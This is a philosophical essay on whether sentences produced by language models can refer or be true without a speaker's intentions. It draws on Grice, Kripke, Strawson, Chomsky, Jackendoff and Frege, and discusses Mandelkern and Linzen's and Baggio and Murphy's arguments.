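# Can the outputs of language models be true or refer without a speaker's intentions?

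## What reference and truth are, and what could have them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Much of its output reads like factual prose. When asked about Spain, a model will produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and most readers will take the sentence to be true and about Madrid. Philosophers of language disagree about whether those readers are right. People who write such a sentence normally intend to tell somebody something, and several influential theories use intentions of that kind to explain meaning, reference and truth. It is also disputed whether a model has any intentions.

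*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts a comparison from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose ants leave a track in the sand that happens to look exactly like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student in a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend, and a language model outputs it too.

Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which is roughly the result that no consistent set of axioms that a machine could list, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, settles every arithmetical question. Giuseppe Peano was an earlier mathematician, best known for a set of axioms for arithmetic. So Luke's text is false, and it is about Peano. The ants have made no mistake, because their track is not about anybody. A passer-by can read the sentence into it, but that reading comes from the passer-by. The question is whether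 the model has made a mistake about Peano, as Luke has, or has only produced text that looks like one. Mandelkern and Linzen lean towards grouping the model with Luke, because its words inherit a history of human use, though they do not think the matter is settled.

### Reference

Reference is the relation between a word, or a person using it, and the thing it picks out. Proper names are the standard examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives "Kyoto", which refers to a city, and "Barack Obama", which refers to a man. Some names, such as "Santa Claus", seem to refer but don't, and it is doubtful that every word refers.

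Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what its words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truth describes an approach, going back to the logician Alfred Tarski, on which "Snow is white" is true if what "snow" refers to satisfies "is white". Similarly, the sentence about Peano is true if the man "Peano" refers to proved that arithmetic is incomplete. If "Peano" refers to nobody in the model's output, no particular person's achievements could make the output true or false. So anyone who denies that a model's words refer will find it hard to call its sentences true, at least when those sentences contain names.

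An older puzzle is whether words refer because people use them to refer, or whether people can use them to refer because the words already do. If reference always comes from an act of referring, it is hard to see how a text without a speaker could refer. Such a text might still refer if words have reference of their own.

### What is true or false

The sentence "I like chocolate" has a single standing meaning in English before anyone uses it, but what it expresses varies with the occasion, since it is about whoever says it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* uses this sentence to show why philosophers have argued over truth-bearers, the things that are in the first place true or false. If Jack likes chocolate, and Jill dislikes it but says "I like chocolate" to please a host, then Jack says something true with the sentence and Jill says something false.

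Suppose Jack and Jill each say "I like chocolate", but only Jack likes it. They use the same sentence type, which is a repeatable pattern of English. If the type were the truth-bearer, it would be true because of Jack and false because of Jill, which is a contradiction. Treating occurrences as the truth-bearers avoids this, because an occurrence is one particular spoken or written instance, and Jack's is true while Jill's is false. A statement is what a person states in using the sentence. Jill's statement is false, but her belief is true, since she knows that she dislikes chocolate. A proposition is what a sentence expresses on an occasion, and other sentences can express the same one. Jill can express the proposition that Jack expressed by telling him "You like chocolate", and a Spanish friend can express it with "A Jack le gusta el chocolate".

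Each candidate has its difficulties. Occurrences are too few. A pack of cards can lie in about 8×10^67 orders, and there is presumably a truth about each, but nobody will ever write enough sentences to describe them all. Making beliefs the truth-bearers has the odd result that nothing would be true in a world without minds, not even that there were no minds. Propositions avoid both problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts them because they are the more favoured candidate, and for convenience and consistency. (The logician Gottlob Frege called them "thoughts", by which he did not mean mental events.) But accepting propositions means accepting abstract objects, which exist nowhere in space or time, and critics add that there is no clear test for when two sentences express the same proposition.

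The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy plays down the choice of what kind of thing can be true. Any candidate has to be meaningful, and the usual ones form a "tight circle": a meaningful sentence expresses a proposition, which a speaker can believe and assert. That is reasonable for people, whose sentences generally come with beliefs and assertions. But a model may produce millions of sentences with no beliefs or assertions behind them. If so, it matters a good deal whether a sentence can be true by itself or only derives its truth from a belief or assertion.

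### What a speaker means

Standing meaning also differs from what a speaker means on a given occasion. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gives the best-known account of speaker meaning, and most arguments about intentions in language start from it.

Grice first sets aside a use of "mean" that doesn't allow for error. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient has measles. Three rings on a bus's bell, however, mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Grice calls this second kind of meaning nonnatural. Since the sentence about Peano is false, any meaning it has must be nonnatural.

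Grice argues that to mean something by an utterance, a speaker must intend an audience to believe something and also intend them to recognise that intention. The second condition is needed because a murderer might leave another man's handkerchief at the scene to make a detective suspect its owner, and the handkerchief would not thereby mean that the owner did it. The two conditions together are still not enough. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, intending her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he intends this, but he shows her that John is dead without telling her so.

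A pair of pictures supplies the missing condition. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X, the photograph will do its work whatever Mr X thinks of the motive; it would have done so if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene is different. It will convince Mr X only if he takes the artist to be informing him of something and not just doodling. Cohen, in the handout *Grice on Meaning*, lays out the resulting definition as three intentions, which in Luke's case come to this:

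1. Luke intends his friend to believe that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.
2. Luke intends his friend to recognise that he intends this.
3. Luke intends his friend to come to believe it by means of that recognition.

Grice then extends the definition from beliefs to other effects, such as getting a man to leave by pointing at the door. He also requires that recognising the intention give the audience a reason for the response, not merely cause it. If somebody blushed automatically at a certain grunt, the grunt would not mean anything, even if it was deliberate.

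Grice holds that "x meant something" is roughly equivalent to "somebody meant something by x". He admits that traffic lights fit this awkwardly, because the change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but it would be strange to name a person who meant it. He thinks that even this case involves some reference to somebody's intentions. He also denies that speakers must form conscious plans, so the lack of an inner monologue about the audience would not by itself show that a speaker, or a model, meant nothing. Grice first tries to explain a word's standing meaning by what people in general intend to bring about with it. If that is right, English words get their meanings from English speakers, but whether anybody meant anything by a particular occurrence of a word in a model's output is a separate question.

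The philosopher Saul Kripke applied Grice's distinction to reference. In Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their language "Jones" names Jones, never Smith, so the word's semantic referent, the thing it picks out in the language, is Jones. But the man they both have in mind is Smith. Speaks, in the teaching notes *Kripke on Donnellan*, quotes Kripke's tentative definition of the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to meet the conditions for being the semantic referent. If Smith is raking and Jones is asleep indoors, the second person has said something false about Jones, though it is true of Smith, the man he had in mind.

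The distinction lets us ask whether "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano without first deciding whether the model has Peano in mind. Intentions still play a role, because Kripke ties semantic reference, within one person's version of the language, to that person's general intention to use the name for a certain object.

### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are units of text and often only parts of words. Millière and Buckner (2024) report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that the program that prepares text for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next token in passages from a huge collection of writing. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it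 responds, to reduce the error. This happens billions of times. To generate text, the trained model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Madrid is the capital of", the token for "Spain" will have most of the probability. The system then samples a token, typically by picking one at random with chances that depend on those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. Because of the sampling, the same question can get differently worded answers.

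This first phase gives a model no intrinsic preference for truth, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank responses for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further changes to the first model. Developers also train models on tasks with results that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code, and reinforce the outputs that succeed. This process does not rule out intentions. Inferring from its mechanism that a model cannot mean anything would be an example of what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. One could equally argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. But the process contains no step that anyone would naturally describe as deciding to tell a reader about Peano, so crediting the model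 with that intention requires further evidence.

### Four questions about one sentence

Discussions of model output often conflate four questions. One is whether the output consists of English words. The shapes of the letters do not settle this, since "pain" spells a word for suffering in English and a word for bread in French, and would spell neither if ants traced it in sand. Mandelkern and Linzen use "word" for any string of symbols, so that a model trivially outputs words and only their meaning is in doubt. On a stricter use, a word is a meaningful item of some language, and whether a model outputs words becomes a substantive question. The model has a better claim to do so than the ants, since its output depends on a great deal of English and follows English grammar.

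Whether the words refer is a separate question from whether they are good English. "Santa Claus lives at the North Pole" is good English, but the name "Santa Claus" refers to nobody. Whether the model itself refers to Peano is another question, about speaker's reference, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave aside.

A question such as "Who was Peano?" is neither true nor false, even though it is an English sentence and the name in it refers. What the words of a declarative sentence mean and refer to may be enough, together with the facts, to make it true or false. Some philosophers hold that somebody must also have used the sentence to state something.

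Assertion is the act of putting something forward as true and taking responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Michael Dummett the view that assertion is like a game defined by its rules. On this view, people who assert something present it as true and are open to criticism if it is false, whatever they wanted to achieve. Timothy Williamson's rule is stricter, and permits people to assert only what they know. A pupil who copies out "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as handwriting practice is not asserting it. Yet the sentence is in English, "Madrid" seems to name the city, and most people would call the sentence true. A model's output could likewise be a true sentence made of English words that refer, without the model asserting anything.

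## Speakers refer and words do not: Strawson, Chomsky and Jackendoff

In "On Referring" (1950), the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson criticized Bertrand Russell's analysis of phrases such as "the king of France". According to Russell, "The king of France is wise" means that France has exactly one king and that he is wise, so the sentence is false because France has no king. Strawson objected that if someone said this seriously today, a listener would not call it untrue. The listener would point out that France has no king, and that the speaker has therefore not said anything true or false about anyone.

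Strawson argues that Russell's mistake came from confusing a sentence with its use. If one man says "The king of France is wise" in the reign of Louis XIV and another says it in the reign of Louis XV, they utter the same sentence with the same meaning but talk about different kings, so one may speak truly and the other falsely. If two men both say it under Louis XIV, they produce two utterances, but Strawson counts them as making one use of the sentence, because they say the same thing about the same king and must be right or wrong together. The sentence by itself is not tied to a particular reign, so it is neither true nor false. For the same reason, the phrase "the king of France" does not mention anybody by itself, and Strawson writes that referring "is something that someone can use an expression to do".

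An expression still has a meaning, which Strawson describes as general directions for using it to refer. He remarks that he could take the thing he calls "my handkerchief" out of his pocket, but not the meaning of the phrase. The course notes *Strawson on Referring* summarize this view as "Expressions don't refer: people do". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, Strawson later revised other parts of his account of reference but always defended this central claim.

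On this view, if a model outputs the sentence about Peano and nobody is using the words, then nobody has referred to Peano, and the output is neither true nor false.

The example of the two reigns, however, shows only that what "the king of France" picks out depends on the occasion, and this could be because of the date rather than anyone's intentions. A rule that the phrase picks out whoever is reigning when the sentence is produced would give the same results, and a machine's output has a date as a person's remark does. Russell replied in 1957 that his own example had been "the present king of France", and that replacing "present" with "in 1905" would remove the variation. The sentence about Peano doesn't vary with the date either, though it might vary because more than one person has had that surname.

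The fact that people use words to refer also doesn't show that words themselves do not refer, just as keys open doors even though people use them to do it. In Kripke's case of the man raking leaves, the speakers have Smith in mind, but "Jones" is still Jones's name in their language. To show that words have no reference of their own, Strawson's followers need a further argument, and the linguist Noam Chomsky has supplied one.

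### London, books and cups of tea

Chomsky rejects the view that a language is a public stock of words attached to things. He studies what he calls an I-language, the system in one person's mind that pairs sounds with meanings. The philosopher Peter Ludlow, in an essay for Antony and Hornstein's *Chomsky and His Critics* (2003), compares the properties of an I-language to a person's rest mass, which is the same anywhere, and contrasts them with weight, which depends on the surroundings. Reference, if it is a relation to things outside the mind, would depend on the surroundings as weight does.

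In *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), Chomsky asks what ordinary words could refer to. Somebody might say that London is so unhappy, ugly and polluted that it should be destroyed and rebuilt a hundred miles away, and Chomsky thinks it could still be the same city afterwards. The people are unhappy, the buildings are ugly and the air is polluted, but whatever survives the move is none of these and is perhaps more like an institution. Chomsky doubts that the world contains any single thing with all these features, or that speakers believe it does, even though they can use a single occurrence of "London" to talk about all of them.

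Books raise a similar problem. Suppose Peter and John each borrow one of a library's two copies of *War and Peace*. They have borrowed the same book if we are thinking of the text, and different books if we are thinking of the paper. Speakers can also think of both at once, as when they say that the book a friend is planning will weigh at least five pounds if he ever writes it.

Chomsky uses another example to challenge Hilary Putnam's view that "water" refers to whatever has the same chemical nature as the stuff in lakes and rivers. A cup filled from the tap contains water, but after someone dips a tea bag in it, it contains tea. Suppose the waterworks has been putting tea into the reservoir as a purifier, so that what comes out of the tap into a second cup is chemically identical to the tea in the first. Chomsky says the second cup contains water. If so, chemistry alone does not determine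 what counts as water.

Chomsky accepts that people talk about London and water. Stainton (2006), in *Meaning and Reference*, a reconstruction of Chomskian arguments, quotes him: "It is not that ordinary discourse fails to talk about the world". His claim is about what a science of language should contain. Sciences generally set aside common-sense categories that do not match anything that explains the phenomena, and Chomsky expects a science of meaning to do the same with cities and cups of tea. *Mind Language and the Limits of Inquiry*, an essay on his philosophy, describes this as a belief that natural science cannot handle semantics if semantics relies on relations between words and objects.

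Stainton also sets out an argument that there are no public words, and so none that could refer. Mandarin and Cantonese count as dialects of Chinese although their speakers cannot understand each other, while Swedish and Danish count as two languages although they are far closer. Colonial history, writing systems and national boundaries explain these groupings better than linguistic facts do. If there is no such thing as English, it is hard to say why the Bombay and Toronto pronunciations of "photographer" are one word, while the Buenos Aires "fotógrafo" is another. There would also be no English word "Peano" from which a model's output could get its reference.

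This matters because text without a speaker would most obviously get its reference from a language that many people share. But the argument relies on a high standard for what is real. Convention also decides where hills stop and mountains begin, yet mountains are real. Chomsky may well be right that no science will discover laws about English as such, but "Madrid" could still name Madrid in English, in the everyday sense in which a city's name in an atlas can be wrong.

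### Meanings as instructions

Stainton, answering on Chomsky's behalf, says that meanings are mental instructions rather than things in the world. The philosopher Paul Pietroski has developed this idea in detail in *Concepts, Meanings and Truth* (2010) and later in the book *Conjoining Meanings* (2018).

In the phrase "brown cow", each word is an instruction to fetch a concept that the hearer associates with it, and the grammar is an instruction to join the two concepts. A hearer who follows these instructions ends up with a complex concept that applies only to things that are both brown and cows. The hearer can do this even if there are no brown cows, and can likewise follow the instructions in "the king of France" whether or not France has a king.

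An instruction of this kind can have more than one acceptable result. "Book" might lead a person to a concept of volumes or to a concept of texts, so the theorist doesn't need to find an object that is both a volume and a text. Pietroski assumes that humans and many other animals already have concepts for thinking about particular individuals that they can track through space and time. Words let people assemble such concepts into new ones. Truth becomes relevant only when someone uses the assembled concept to make a judgement. The meaning of the sentence limits what that judgement can be, but doesn't by itself determine truth conditions.

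This is close to Strawson's "general directions", except that the directions are addressed to a system in the mind. The account describes fairly well how a reader understands a model's output. A reader who sees the sentence about Peano fetches the concepts and assembles them, as they would on receiving Luke's text. The account applies to the model itself only if the model has concepts to assemble, and Pietroski's theory of human language does not settle whether it does.

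### Notations that people design to refer

Chomsky allows that terms invented for science may refer in the philosopher's sense, because their users have made that a goal. A physicist who introduces the term "electron" means it to stand for something that exists, and physicists would give the term up if they decided that no such thing existed. Chomsky denies that ordinary words work the same way. Stainton notes that Frege, Russell and Tarski, who devised the formal languages on which later philosophers modelled English, also rejected the idea of treating a natural language, with its messy details, like that.

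The exception is important for language models because they write a great deal of mathematics, chemistry and computer code. Suppose a model outputs "7 × 8 = 54". Mathematicians have fixed what the numerals stand for, and on that reading the equation is false. The examples of London and tea don't cast doubt on this. Chomsky could still object that the model does not share the mathematicians' goal, but that objection concerns the model's standing among users of the notation and does not rely on the general thesis that words do not refer. "Electron" in a model's English sentence is a mixed case, because it is a technical term among mostly ordinary words.

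### The world as a speaker conceives it

Ray Jackendoff, a linguist who studied under Chomsky, agrees that the study of meaning should be a study of minds, but keeps the notions of reference and truth. Philosophers usually say that a phrase refers to an entity in the world. Jackendoff's *Foundations of Language* (2002) replaces this with the claim that a speaker judges a phrase, uttered in a context, to refer to an entity in the world as that speaker conceptualises it. He treats truth the same way.

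Jackendoff (2003), in *Précis of Foundations of Language*, illustrates the approach with the phrase "my cat", which seems to pick out an animal. In the speaker's mind, the sound of the phrase is connected to the concepts of a feline and of its belonging to the speaker. This doesn't explain how the speaker gets from these concepts to the actual animal. Jackendoff points out that babies and apes, which have no language, have to solve the same problem. Something in the environment acts on the visual system and produces activity in the brain, and the creature experiences a real object in the world. He concludes that reference is at bottom "a problem about perception and cognition". Language connects to a world that the perceiver has already organised into stable objects located in space.

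Jackendoff's *A User's Guide to Thought and Meaning* (2012) distinguishes two perspectives. From the ordinary perspective, the sun sets, words refer to things and some sentences are true. From the cognitive perspective, we ask what happens in people's minds when a phrase seems to them to refer or a sentence seems true, just as an astronomer explains a sunset by the Earth's rotation. Jackendoff wants to keep both perspectives and thinks many puzzles come from mixing them.

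Jackendoff and Chomsky disagree about how language is organised. In Chomsky's grammar, syntax generates the structure of a sentence, and its sound and meaning are derived from that structure. Jackendoff calls this "syntactocentric" and proposes three independent systems, for sound, syntax and meaning, with rules that match up what they produce. Meaning could then exist without syntax, as it may in apes. They also disagree about whether to keep the word "reference". Chomsky suspects that natural language may have only syntax and pragmatics, that is, an internal system and the many ways people use it. He counts a mapping from words to mental representations as syntax too. Ludlow places Jackendoff's early work among theories of that mapping, and adds that many philosophers would consider it a misuse to call the mapping "reference".

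Mistakes are hard for Jackendoff to explain. Luke thinks that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, so in the world as Luke conceives it, Peano did. If truth is relative to that world, Luke's text is true for Luke. Jackendoff can answer that people conceive of the world as something they may be wrong about, and that Luke will take the claim back once he learns about Gödel. This explains why Luke would change his mind, but not why he was wrong beforehand. Explaining that seems to require the ordinary notion of truth, which Jackendoff keeps under the ordinary perspective.

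Another critique, *The nature of semantics*, argues that Jackendoff's case against theories that connect language to the world rests on questionable philosophical assumptions. But his Précis does not depend on refuting those theories. He argues that even if they are worth pursuing, it is also worth finding out how language users connect language to the world, whether one calls that semantics or "shmenantics".

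### How much the examples prove

Ludlow thinks that Chomsky's views leave room for the kind of semantics many philosophers want. He suspects that many philosophers think of reference as a relation with at least four terms: a speaker, an expression, a context and some aspect of the world, rather than as a direct relation between a word and something in the world. If context helps to settle reference, we should expect "London" to pick out buildings in one conversation and people in another, so this variation can't by itself show that there is no reference.

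In his reply in Antony and Hornstein's volume, Chomsky calls the four-term relation "entirely innocent", since people obviously do use expressions to refer to things in particular circumstances. But he denies that this is the beginning of a theory. He imagines a Martian scientist who studies humans as humans study insects. The human subjects explain that "book" refers to books and "flaw" to flaws, but the Martian learns nothing from this about what they understand by books and flaws, or how they came to understand it. Chomsky adds that phoneticians would never have discovered much if they had been content to observe that words have sounds.

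He supports the point by comparing two English sentences that look alike, "There is a fly in the bottle" and "There is a flaw in the argument". English speakers accept "There is a fly believed to be in the bottle" but balk at "There is a flaw believed to be in the argument". Someone who says only that "fly" refers to flies and "flaw" to flaws is likely to miss this difference. The example is a good reason to want more than reference from a theory of meaning, but it gives little reason to think that "fly" does not refer to flies, since someone who believes that words refer can accept that there is more to explain.

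Sentences in which a book is both a text and a physical object are harder for Ludlow's sort of reply, because context cannot choose just one of the two. Linguists call applying predicates of different kinds to one noun "copredication". In "Composing Criteria of Individuation in Copredication" (2016), the linguist Matthew Gotham proposes a formal treatment in which a book is a composite of a physical volume and a text. The composite is heavy because the volume is, and informative because the text is.

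The hard part is explaining how we count books. "Fred picked up and mastered three books" is false if Fred dealt only with three copies of one novel, or with one volume containing three novels. Gotham solves this by including in the meanings of the words a specification of what makes things count as distinct. "Picked up" requires physically distinct volumes and "mastered" requires distinct texts, so the sentence requires three composites that differ from one another in both ways. This account gets the truth conditions right by appealing to objects.

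Internalists have two answers. One is that no entity can be both concrete and abstract, so "book" cannot refer to such an entity. A composite avoids this objection because it only needs one concrete part and one abstract part. The other answer is Chomsky's objection to formal models in general. He regards the theory as a kind of syntax until somebody says what the individuals in the model are, in terms that don't depend on language. That is a reasonable demand to make of a science, but Gotham could still be right about when the sentence is true.

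A puzzle about events that goes back to Pietroski is more troublesome. John and James are hunting each other. John chases James athletically but not skilfully, and James chases John unathletically but skilfully. If there is only one event, it is both athletic and unathletic. A believer in reference can say that two chases happen in the same place at the same time. Chomsky would want a reason beyond the grammar of the sentences for counting two chases.

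The examples make it doubtful that linguistics will pair each word with an object that some other science recognises. They are much weaker evidence that a sentence using the name "London" is not about London, or that it cannot be true. In his reply, Chomsky allows that "ordinary usage is fine as it is" and objects only to drawing metaphysical conclusions from it.

### Text from a language model

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, apply this tradition to Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They first raise a worry about their own view. If the names in a model's output refer to nobody, it is unclear how anyone could sort the true statements in its biography of Peano from the false ones, and checking model output is an important public task. If "Peano taught in Bologna" were false only because of how readers interpret it, we would have to judge machine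 text "in an arena of competing interpreters and interpretations".

They still conclude that neither language models nor their words can refer. They quote Strawson's doctrine with approval and, like Chomsky and Pietroski, take words to be instructions to systems in the mind. They grant that theories based on the history of a word fit a narrow class of expressions, mainly proper names, but think that even there an explanation of how a word refers has to appeal to the mind. They argue that Luke's text and the ants' track give the reader's language faculty exactly the same data. For all the reader knows, a virus on the phone composed Luke's message. But in Luke's case the reader suspects that somebody meant something, and interprets the message accordingly. Since models cannot form communicative intentions, a reader can judge their output true or false only in relation to the reader's own language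 capacity.

The comparison with the virus is weaker than it looks. A shopkeeper may be unable to tell a forged banknote from a genuine one, but the two still differ in where they came from. So the difference between Luke's text and the ants' track need not lie in the reader, even though a reader can't tell them apart. Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on pictures of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and say that its output would obviously have no philosophical import, however fluent it was. But Mandelkern and Linzen could agree that the model's words do not refer, because nobody used the ants' trails to talk about anything.

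The argument also combines two separate claims. The first, that words never refer, applies to Luke's words as much as to a model's, so it gives no reason to treat the model as worse off. The second, that the model has no communicative intentions, does set it apart, but Baggio and Murphy offer little argument for it. They say that models "patently lack" the capacity, and that a model which plays a character with intentions does not thereby have any. They may be right, but the claim needs evidence from the study of such machines. Their remarks about people are also in tension. They suspect at one point that referential contact with the external world is beyond humans and machines alike, but later write that models lack the mental structures people need to refer to aspects of the world. The two passages are consistent only if people refer indirectly, through their own mental models of the world,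 and no word ever refers directly.

Chomsky himself has criticized language models for other failings. In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", a 2023 article for the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull complained that such programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as humanly possible ones, and that they predict without explaining. If the first complaint is right, models don't have an I-language, and Chomsky's theory of meaning doesn't apply to them. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested that complaint in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on versions of English with unnatural word orders and grammatical rules. The models had more trouble learning these than ordinary English. This is evidence against the complaint as stated, but far from enough to show that models have an I-language. Baggio and Murphy cite another 2023 article,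 which Chomsky wrote with Thomas Bever and others, to support their view that models lack the cognitive systems that give human expressions their meaning.

In Jackendoff's theory, whether a system's phrases refer depends instead on whether the system conceives of a world containing individuals that the phrases can connect to. This doesn't require an intention to communicate, since babies and apes pick out objects without one. A model trained only on text has no perception to build such a world from, but many current models also process images. A follower of Jackendoff would therefore need to know how a model represents things, and couldn't settle the question by showing that it has no intention to communicate.

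### Whether being about Peano is enough for being false

Baggio and Murphy recognize that denying reference creates a problem for the fact-checker. They suggest that a model's output can be about whatever it would be about if a human had generated it. On their view, a model's summary of some physics papers is about electrons, even though the model cannot refer to electrons.

Being about a subject isn't enough to make a sentence false. "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and "Peano did not prove that arithmetic is incomplete" are about the same man and the same theorem, but only one of them is false. The question "Did Peano prove it?" is also about them, and it is neither true nor false. The philosopher David Lewis treats a subject matter as a way of sorting possibilities into groups whose members are alike with respect to that subject. The subject "who proved incompleteness" puts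 the possibilities in which Gödel did it in one group and those in which Peano did in another. A sentence can be false only if it rules out the group containing what actually happened, and a subject matter sorts the possibilities without ruling any out.

One could easily extend the proposal to say that a model's sentence is false if a person who sincerely wrote the same words would have said something false. "Peano taught in Bologna" would then be false, because Peano taught in Turin. But the ants' track would also be false, since Luke said something false with the same words, and Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to avoid that result. Shared names are also a problem. If a model writes "Smith resigned", whether the sentence is false depends on which Smith the imagined person would have had in mind, and there may be no answer unless the surrounding text makes that clear.

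Alternatively, the reader might supply what is missing. Baggio and Murphy say that Luke's text is false according to "our internal models of the world", which could mean two things. If the reader only interprets the sentence, taking it to say of Peano that he proved incompleteness, then the facts about Peano make it false, and a reader who shares Luke's mistake is mistaken too. The fact-checker can then be right to call the sentence false, although it has no truth value until somebody interprets it. If the reader's beliefs also decide whether the sentence is true, then it is true for anyone who thinks Peano proved the theorem, and the problem of competing interpreters returns.

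The electron example suggests a firmer basis than either. Baggio and Murphy explain that the summary is about electrons because human language has a "rigid designator" for them in the word "electron". A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. If a language contains such a term, one of its words picks something out, whoever uses it. This would explain very well why a model's summary can be wrong about electrons, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that words do not refer. Baggio and Murphy could take the phrase as shorthand for the way people use "electron". In that case, the summary is wrong about electrons because of a practice among people, and they would still have to explain why text from a model falls under that practice when the ants' track does not.

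## Thoughts are true or false, and sentences through them: Frege

Strawson held that nothing is true or false until somebody uses a sentence to say something. A generation earlier, Gottlob Frege (1918) argued in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought") that truth belongs to the proposition a sentence expresses, which would be true or false even if nobody ever expressed it. If he is right, the proposition that Madrid is the capital of Spain needs no speaker in order to be true. Someone who denies that a model's sentences are true then has to argue that they fail to express such propositions.

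### Why truth is not a likeness

People call pictures, ideas, sentences and thoughts true, and Frege finds the mixture suspicious. We can see and touch both pictures and leaves, but nobody calls a leaf true. Frege says the difference is that somebody intends the picture to show something. A viewer who doesn't know that a picture is supposed to show Cologne Cathedral has nothing to compare it with.

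Frege rejects the view that truth is a correspondence between a picture and the thing it depicts. He objects that "true" does not look like a word for a relation, since when we call something true we don't mention a second thing for it to match. He also thinks that two things could correspond perfectly only if they coincided. One might test a banknote by superimposing it on a genuine one in a stereoscope, but it would be absurd to try this with a gold coin and a twenty-mark note, and an idea of a cathedral can't coincide with a cathedral either. If the match is always imperfect, nothing is wholly true, and Frege holds that what is only half true is untrue.

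Frege argues that truth can't be defined as an idea's matching a thing in some specified respect. To apply this definition, we would have to ask whether it is true that the idea matches the thing in that respect, which is the same kind of question again. He thinks any definition of truth would fail for this reason, because a definition lists features, and we would always have to ask whether it is true that a given case has them.

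This last argument is weaker than it looks. In the same essay, Frege says that "I smell the scent of violets" seems to have the same content as "It is true that I smell the scent of violets". By that reasoning, asking whether it is true that an idea matches the cathedral is just asking whether it matches, so no further inquiry has to come first. But the point about the leaf doesn't depend on the regress. We can also see and touch the ants' track, and its shape alone doesn't make it true or false.

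Frege treats talk of true pictures as a loose way of talking about sentences, such as "My idea corresponds to Cologne Cathedral". But a sentence, as a series of sounds or marks, is hardly a better candidate for truth than a leaf. So he adds that when we call a sentence true, we really mean that its sense is true. He calls the sense of a declarative sentence a thought, whether it is true or false. A sentence is therefore true only in that it expresses a true thought.

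### Neither things nor ideas

Frege contrasts thoughts with ideas, his word for sense impressions, feelings, wishes and the like. He imagines walking with a colour-blind companion who cannot find a strawberry among its leaves. Once Frege picks the berry and holds it up, both men see the same berry, but each has his own impression of it, and nobody can compare the two impressions. An idea cannot exist unless somebody has it, and no two people have the same one.

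Frege argues that thoughts are not ideas. If the Pythagorean theorem were an idea, you and I would each have our own theorem, and the two could not contradict each other. Frege compares this to two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the one in his own pocket. People would have no science in common. Thoughts are not things in the outer world either, because nobody can perceive them with the senses, so Frege concludes that we must recognise a "third realm". The theorem is timelessly true, and it was true before anybody discovered it, just as a planet was already interacting with other planets before anybody saw it.

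This shows that people can think the same thing, but it does not quite establish a third realm, because some shared things are man-made. A chess opening is neither a private idea nor a physical object, yet it exists only because people invented chess. Frege could answer that the theorem was true before there were any people, whereas chess openings did not yet exist. This reply is strong for mathematics, but less obviously so for the thought that Madrid is a capital.

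Frege also made a remark that bears on the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of inferring from a model's mechanism alone that it cannot mean anything. In an 1897 manuscript, which *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic* excerpts in English, he compares the dance of atoms in his brain to eddies in a river and says it would be absurd to call either of them true, because they are "simply processes". The arithmetic inside a model is simply a process too, but so is the activity of a human brain when described at that level.

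### Sense, reference and truth value

In "On Sense and Reference" (1892), Frege asks why "The morning star is the evening star" was worth discovering when "The morning star is the morning star" was not. Both names refer to Venus. He answers that a name has a sense as well as a reference, and the sense is the way the name presents the thing it refers to. He compares this to looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon corresponds to the reference. The image inside the telescope corresponds to the sense, because it shows the moon from only one side but several observers can use it. The image on each observer's retina corresponds to an idea.

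His German word for reference is *Bedeutung*, which ordinarily means "meaning". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* prefers the translation "significance" and describes the trouble scholars have had translating *Bedeutung*.

The sense of a name is part of a thought, but the thing the name refers to is not. A 1906 fragment in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic* uses the example of Mont Blanc. People can think that Mont Blanc is over 4000 metres high, but the snowy mountain itself is not part of their thought.

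Frege then asks whether a whole sentence has a reference. If we replace "the morning star" with "the evening star" in "The morning star is a body illuminated by the Sun", the thought changes, because someone who doesn't know that they are the same body could accept one sentence and doubt the other. The sentence's truth value (true or false) stays the same. Frege concludes that the truth value is the sentence's reference, so all true sentences refer to one object, the True. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, but they can deny that truth is an object that sentences name and still agree that a sentence's truth value depends on what its parts refer to.

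That dependence decides what he says about empty names. "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep" has a sense, which readers of Homer follow easily. If "Odysseus" refers to nobody, the sentence is neither true nor false. Strawson reached a similar verdict about the king of France, but in Strawson's view the speaker has failed to make a true or false statement, whereas Frege's sentence still expresses a thought. (In the 1897 manuscript he is less generous and speaks of "mock thoughts".)

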